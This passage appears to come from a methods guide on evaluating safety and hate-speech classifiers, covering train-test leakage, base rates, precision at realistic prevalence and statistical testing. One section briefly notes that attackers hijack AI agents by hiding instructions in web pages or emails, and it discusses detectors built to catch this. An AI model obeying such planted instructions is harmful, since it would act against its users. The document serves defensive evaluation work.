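SMOTE creates near-copies instead. To reach the same balance, it generates 98 synthetic points from each real harmful example, placing each a random fraction of the way towards a neighbour. About 78 of these end up in the training data, and the one closest to the real example is, on average, only 1.3% of the way to a neighbour. Almost all the harmful examples in the test set are also synthetic.

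Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, demonstrated the effect on data whose features could not predict the labels. They generated 10,000 points with five random features and labelled a random 10% of them positive. ROC-AUC was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split, 0.48 when they applied it after the split, and 0.49 without SMOTE. The last two scores are about the same as guessing.

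They then examined research on predicting premature birth from the electrical activity of the womb. The public dataset has 300 recordings, of which 38 come from pregnancies that ended early. Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine learning studies of these data, many with near-perfect results, and suspected that 11 had oversampled before splitting. They rebuilt the methods of all 11. These are the ROC-AUC results for four of them:

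| Classifier | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
| Support vector machine | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| Random forest | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

With the correct order, the 11 methods scored between 0.47 and 0.62. The SMOTE survey by Intharah and colleagues describes this as the collapse of more than 20 studies, but only 11 had this fault and were tested. Some of the others had different problems. Eight used a subset of the recordings, usually without giving a reason, and two cut recordings into segments, which is safe only if all segments of a recording stay on the same side of the split.

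Although the rebuilt methods may differ in detail from the originals, Vandewiele and colleagues filled in missing details as favourably as they could and still came close to the published scores only with the wrong order. The scores can also be checked arithmetically, because with 38 positive cases recall can take only certain values, and some combinations of scores are impossible. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) used this kind of check and found scores from the preterm research that could not have come from five-fold cross-validation on the original data.

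Resampling before splitting is a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues took a random sample of papers that apply existing resampling methods to practical problems, and examined the full text of 110. Researchers resampled the whole dataset before splitting it in 46 papers and resampled only the training data in 41. The order was unclear in the other 23. After weighting by publication period, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications resample first, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%. This estimate counts the unclear papers as correct, so the true share may be higher. They also found eight studies that compared the two orders, and all eight reported inflated results from resampling first.

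### Shared seeds in safety datasets

Safety datasets are prone to the same fault because developers often build many examples from one seed prompt. If a language model writes five paraphrases of every prompt and the team then splits the data randomly 80/20, almost every original prompt in the test set will have a paraphrase in the training set.

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) used several attack methods to collect answers from 16 language models to 9,968 prompts. This gave them 563,216 prompt-answer pairs, about 57 per prompt. With a random split, the same prompt could have appeared in both the training and test data, and a classifier could have recognised it instead of judging the answer. They therefore kept all pairs with the same prompt together, but did not measure how much a random split would have inflated the results. Grouping by exact wording misses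 paraphrases, and their prompts came from 14 partly overlapping datasets.

Their final test used two separate benchmarks, which avoids that problem but introduces another, because the labels describe the prompts rather than the answers. If a language model refuses a harmful prompt and the classifier correctly passes the refusal, the test counts this as a miss.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They excluded one of 27 public safety datasets because it used a single template and had 53.6% label leakage between training and test. In many of the others, the words alone were enough to predict the label. They therefore built their own datasets from pairs of texts that differ in only a few words, and kept both texts in each pair together when splitting the data.

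Even keeping each pair together may not be enough. For the harmful requests, a language model wrote about 474,000 pairs from at most 183,660 seeds, so many seeds produced several pairs. Wu and Wei list the pair, not the seed, as the unit they kept together, so two rewrites of one request could fall on opposite sides of the split unless another check prevented it. Their datasets of factual statements have a stricter split, which holds out whole types of fact, such as where people were buried.

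Near-copies are hard to find by comparing characters. *TAP* (2026) used 2,851 unsafe training prompts, including about 2,000 paraphrases, and made sure that no test prompt shared its first 60 characters with any of them. A paraphrase with a new opening would pass that check, so the paper also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Only 2 of 144 test prompts had a similarity above 0.90 to a training prompt, and these shared a template but had different targets.

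Zheng and colleagues ran a similar check on StepGuard and found that at least 99.7% of the test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to every training instruction. Similarity scores don't measure whether overlap improves the results, so they also trained a version on filtered data to test the effect of shared tool descriptions, and its performance did not consistently fall.

Exact copies of test examples in the training data can raise scores substantially. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found that adding 20% of the test set to the training data of models that detect security flaws in code raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. The models trained on exact copies for ten passes, so a few paraphrases would probably have a smaller effect.

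Examples can also share a source without sharing any text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts, 11 of which contained only one class. A classifier can label prompts from those 11 by recognising the dataset's style, without recognising an attack. ROC-AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Another classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

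Part of that drop may be an artefact, because Fomin pooled scores from classifiers trained on different data, and those scores may be on different scales. But accuracy also fell by 1 to 25 percentage points on each of the six datasets that had their own test split. Balancing the classes did not close the gap. A team that expects new kinds of traffic should therefore hold out whole sources as well as random groups.

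### HateDay

A clean split between training and test data doesn't help if the team filtered or enriched the whole dataset first, because both sets then have the same gaps. Only a sample of real traffic can reveal those gaps.

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew such a sample from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all, and three annotators labelled each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

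They tested public hate speech models on these tweets, on academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of functional tests for known difficulties. Average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on the academic datasets and 87.2% on the functional tests. The gap varied a lot between languages, as the results for Perspective, a widely used moderation service, show:

| Language | Academic datasets | Functional tests | Random tweets |
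|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |

These figures don't show that the models rank real tweets worse than academic examples. Random scores would give an average precision of about 0.7% on the random tweets, and the models' 9.4% is about 13 times that. If 31% of the academic examples were hateful, as in the usual English datasets, the models' 40% on them would be only 1.3 times what random scores give. The models may even rank real tweets better, since most of them are easy. Reporting ROC-AUC on each dataset would have helped to separate ranking quality from the effect of how common hate is.

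Moderators still have to work with the low precision, as with the Nigerian tweets. The best model did not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold on any of the 12 samples.

Much of the trouble came from tweets that were merely offensive. The annotators called a tweet hateful if it attacked someone for belonging to a group ("Greens are vermin"), and offensive if it was only insulting or vulgar ("Stop spewing rubbish, fool"). Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones. On average, they made up 32% of the 50 tweets with the highest hate scores.

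Suppose 100,000 tweets include 700 hateful and 7,000 offensive ones, and a model flags 60% of the hateful tweets, 10% of the offensive ones and 0.2% of the rest. It flags 420 hateful, 700 offensive and about 185 other tweets, so its precision is 32%. On a test set without offensive tweets, its precision would be about 69%. Removing borderline examples from the test data therefore hides this loss of precision. But if the platform's rules also forbid insults, many of the flags on offensive tweets are correct.

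### Guard models at realistic base rates

The same gap appears in tests of detectors for AI agents. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited 11 evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's actions. In the test sets that mixed normal cases with attacks or anomalies, the latter made up 16% to 86% of cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

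They then tested their own detectors. One had a ROC-AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each hijacked session it found. Changing only the share of deliberately difficult harmless sessions moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. The precision formula therefore requires a false positive rate from typical traffic as well as a realistic base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, because the true one is seldom known.

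Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, tested guard models on 3,000 randomly chosen Polish prompts from real users. Annotators checked every prompt that at least one model had flagged, and judged each model by its own definition of unsafe content. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Model | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
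| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.8% |

Bielik Guard and Qwen3Guard each found 66 unsafe prompts, but Qwen3Guard raised 27 times as many false alarms. The two sets of 66 may differ, because the models use different definitions of unsafe. Bielik Guard had an advantage, because its developers ran the test and had trained it on similar Polish prompts. Nobody labelled the prompts that every model marked safe, so recall is unknown.

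An earlier version of Bielik Guard, which differed from the later one only in its threshold for crime, flagged 110 prompts, 74 of them correctly. The new threshold raised precision from 67% to 78% but produced eight fewer correct flags. On a benchmark made up mostly of crime, recall fell from 70% to 56%. A team that looked only at precision would have missed the drop in recall.

Górski and colleagues, who trained another Polish classifier, warn that model rankings on such traffic don't carry over to test sets where nearly half or most of the examples are harmful, because models that flag a lot score better on those sets.

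Models with similar F1 scores can also perform very differently when false alarms are limited. In the developers' own test of *Iris Content Guard* (2026), their model and DeepSeek had almost the same F1 on requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, their model caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. If 1% of requests were harmful, their precision would be about 14% and 9%, so a 5% limit is still too loose for most uses.

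Small differences in the false positive rate matter too. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to analysts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 750 at 1.5%. If a test has 1,000 safe messages and the filter flags ten, the 95% interval for the false positive rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, so 1,000 messages are too few to distinguish the two rates.

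The paper sets the threshold by conformal calibration. Suppose a team scores 999 safe messages and uses the tenth-highest score as its threshold. A new safe message then has at most a 1% chance of scoring higher, averaged over possible samples. This holds only if the new messages come from the same stream as the 999.

### Keeping two test samples

To find out what a preprocessing step changed, a team needs one random sample and one sample enriched with harmful messages. The random sample should be taken from the stream before any step of the pipeline. It gives unbiased estimates of the base rate, the false positive rate and calibration, but it usually contains too few harmful messages to study each type of harm.

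The enriched sample contains more harmful messages, and the team records the chance that each message had of being selected. Each labelled message gets a weight equal to the number of messages it represents. Suppose a team sorts 100,000 messages by score into three groups and labels some of each:

| Scores | Messages | Labelled | Weight | Harmful in sample | Estimated total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
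| Highest | 1,000 | 250 | 4 | 150 | 600 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 300 | 30 | 9 | 270 |
| Lowest | 90,000 | 900 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

If the classifier flags only the first group, its estimated recall is 600 / 970, or 62%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 150 / 160, or 94%. The weighted estimate is still fragile, because it would have been 56% if the annotators had found two harmful messages in the last group instead of one.

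*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used this method to check a classifier of written rules for AI coding agents. The researchers labelled 60 rules from each of three groups, with weights of 63.18, 12.10 and 2.40, and estimated a recall of 100% and a precision of 35%. The true recall could be lower, because even if none of the 60 rules from the largest group were a miss, up to 5% of that group, or about 190 rules, could be.

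A team comparing two pipelines should group messages by the higher of the two scores each message receives. If it grouped them by the old pipeline's score alone, most harmful messages that only the new pipeline recognises would fall in the group with the fewest labels per message.

### Changing one step at a time

The team should then train the old pipeline and a version with a single step changed, repeating both with several random seeds to see how much results vary by chance. If two runs of the old pipeline give different verdicts on 1.5% of messages, and the old and new pipelines differ on 1.8%, most of the changed verdicts come from ordinary predictive multiplicity, not from the changed step.

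Testing a filter also requires a control, because filtering shrinks the training set as well as changing its content. The team can delete the same number of examples at random and compare the results.

Liu's study of resampling is a useful model. Liu ran five-fold cross-validation with ten seeds for every dataset and method, and resampled only within the training part of each round. To compare two methods, Liu matched their results by dataset, model and seed and used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether increases and decreases of similar size balance out. Liu also reported Cliff's delta:

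δ = P(a result from A is higher than one from B) − P(it is lower)

Delta measures how consistently one method scores higher than the other. For SMOTE with Platt scaling, the slight drop in ROC-AUC was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but delta was −0.07, which is negligible. The p-value also needs careful interpretation, because ten seeds on one dataset are not equivalent to ten independent datasets. With only five datasets, a small p-value is weak evidence of how the method would do on a sixth.

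Changing the strength of a step can give better evidence than turning it on and off. When Liu increased the amount of SMOTE in stages, average calibration error rose at each stage, from 0.082 to 0.089. A steady increase is harder to explain by chance than a single difference, though this increase is small.

The team should compare the pipelines at the old threshold to see what would happen if the operator replaced only the classifier. It should also compare them at thresholds where both flag the same share of traffic, to see whether the ranking of messages has changed. In either case, the team has to choose the thresholds on separate data, as Abbasi and colleagues did by finding the score that flagged 80% of the attacks in their training data.

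A team can use calibration to check whether a preprocessing step had the expected effect. If a filter kept 95% of safe messages and 50% of harmful ones, the calibration intercept on the random sample should rise by log(0.95 / 0.50), or about 0.64. A very different change suggests that the filter also affected which messages look harmful, or that the model did not follow the formula.

### Finding the verdicts that changed

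Two pipelines can have the same recall and still miss different messages. Suppose each catches 240 of 300 harmful messages, but the new one has gained 18 crude insults and lost 18 veiled threats. Recall by harm type would show the change. Reading the messages may show why. For instance, all the lost threats may have been phrased as jokes. The person reading them should not know which pipeline gave which verdict.

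Changed verdicts also allow a more sensitive test than comparing two recall figures. The exact form of McNemar's test uses only the harmful messages on which the two pipelines disagree. Suppose the new pipeline misses 13 veiled threats that the old one caught and catches 2 that the old one missed. If the preprocessing step made no difference, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.7% of the time.

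But a team that tests many harm types will find some apparent changes by chance. With 14 independent types and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is 51%. The Holm correction, which Liu also used, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Here, it raises the p-value from 0.7% to about 10%, so the team should collect more veiled threats before drawing a conclusion.

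### What a few harmful cases can show

The number of harmful test cases sets a limit on all these comparisons. If a classifier catches 24 of 30 self-harm messages, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 63% to 90%. The Wilson formula gives this interval, with p for the measured recall, n for the number of harmful cases and z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

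A pipeline that truly catches 65% of these messages could easily produce the same result as one that catches 85%. If the pipeline catches 240 of 300 messages, the interval narrows to between 75% and 84%. A random sample would have to be enormous to contain 300 cases of a rare harm, so most of the evidence about recall for such harms must come from the enriched sample. The Wilson formula assumes equal weights, so a team with weighted data should estimate its interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the labelled messages within each group and recalculating recall.

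A test set also becomes less reliable each time the team uses it to make a choice. In 35 of the 71 method studies that Intharah and colleagues audited, the researchers chose settings using results on the evaluation data. The researchers in one study tried 294 settings for their own method and two for SMOTE. A team can avoid this bias by making its choices on validation data and using a final test sample only once.

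### Records that let others check

Outsiders can check for leakage only if they know where each example came from. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 datasets in a standard time series archive and found that the test data were not independent of the training data in 41 of them. In 17 datasets, identical series appeared in both the training and test sets, affecting up to 37% of the test set. Another 65 datasets lacked the information needed to check for shared sources.

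Safety datasets can lose this information too. Wu and Wei document their data in great detail, but the collection scripts for 17 of their 31 sources of harmful requests no longer exist. A team should save the following while it builds its pipeline:

- the source, seed prompt and group of every example, including those it later removes
- the order of the steps, with the code, settings, random seeds and versions of any models that wrote or labelled text
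- the number of examples before and after each step, by label and by type of harm
- the selection probability of every test example, and the original votes of its annotators
- the thresholds, the data used to choose them and the base rate assumed for precision
- the scores from every run, so that others can recalculate calibration and find changed verdicts

Under the medical reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI, researchers who correct for class imbalance should state why and how they did so, and report any later recalibration.

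The team may not be able to obtain these records for models built elsewhere. Górski and colleagues could verify that their four test sets were absent from the training data of their own classifier and of Bielik Guard, but could only presume this for Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and HerBERT-PL-Guard. Newly collected traffic avoids most of this uncertainty, because a model can't have trained on messages written after its training ended.
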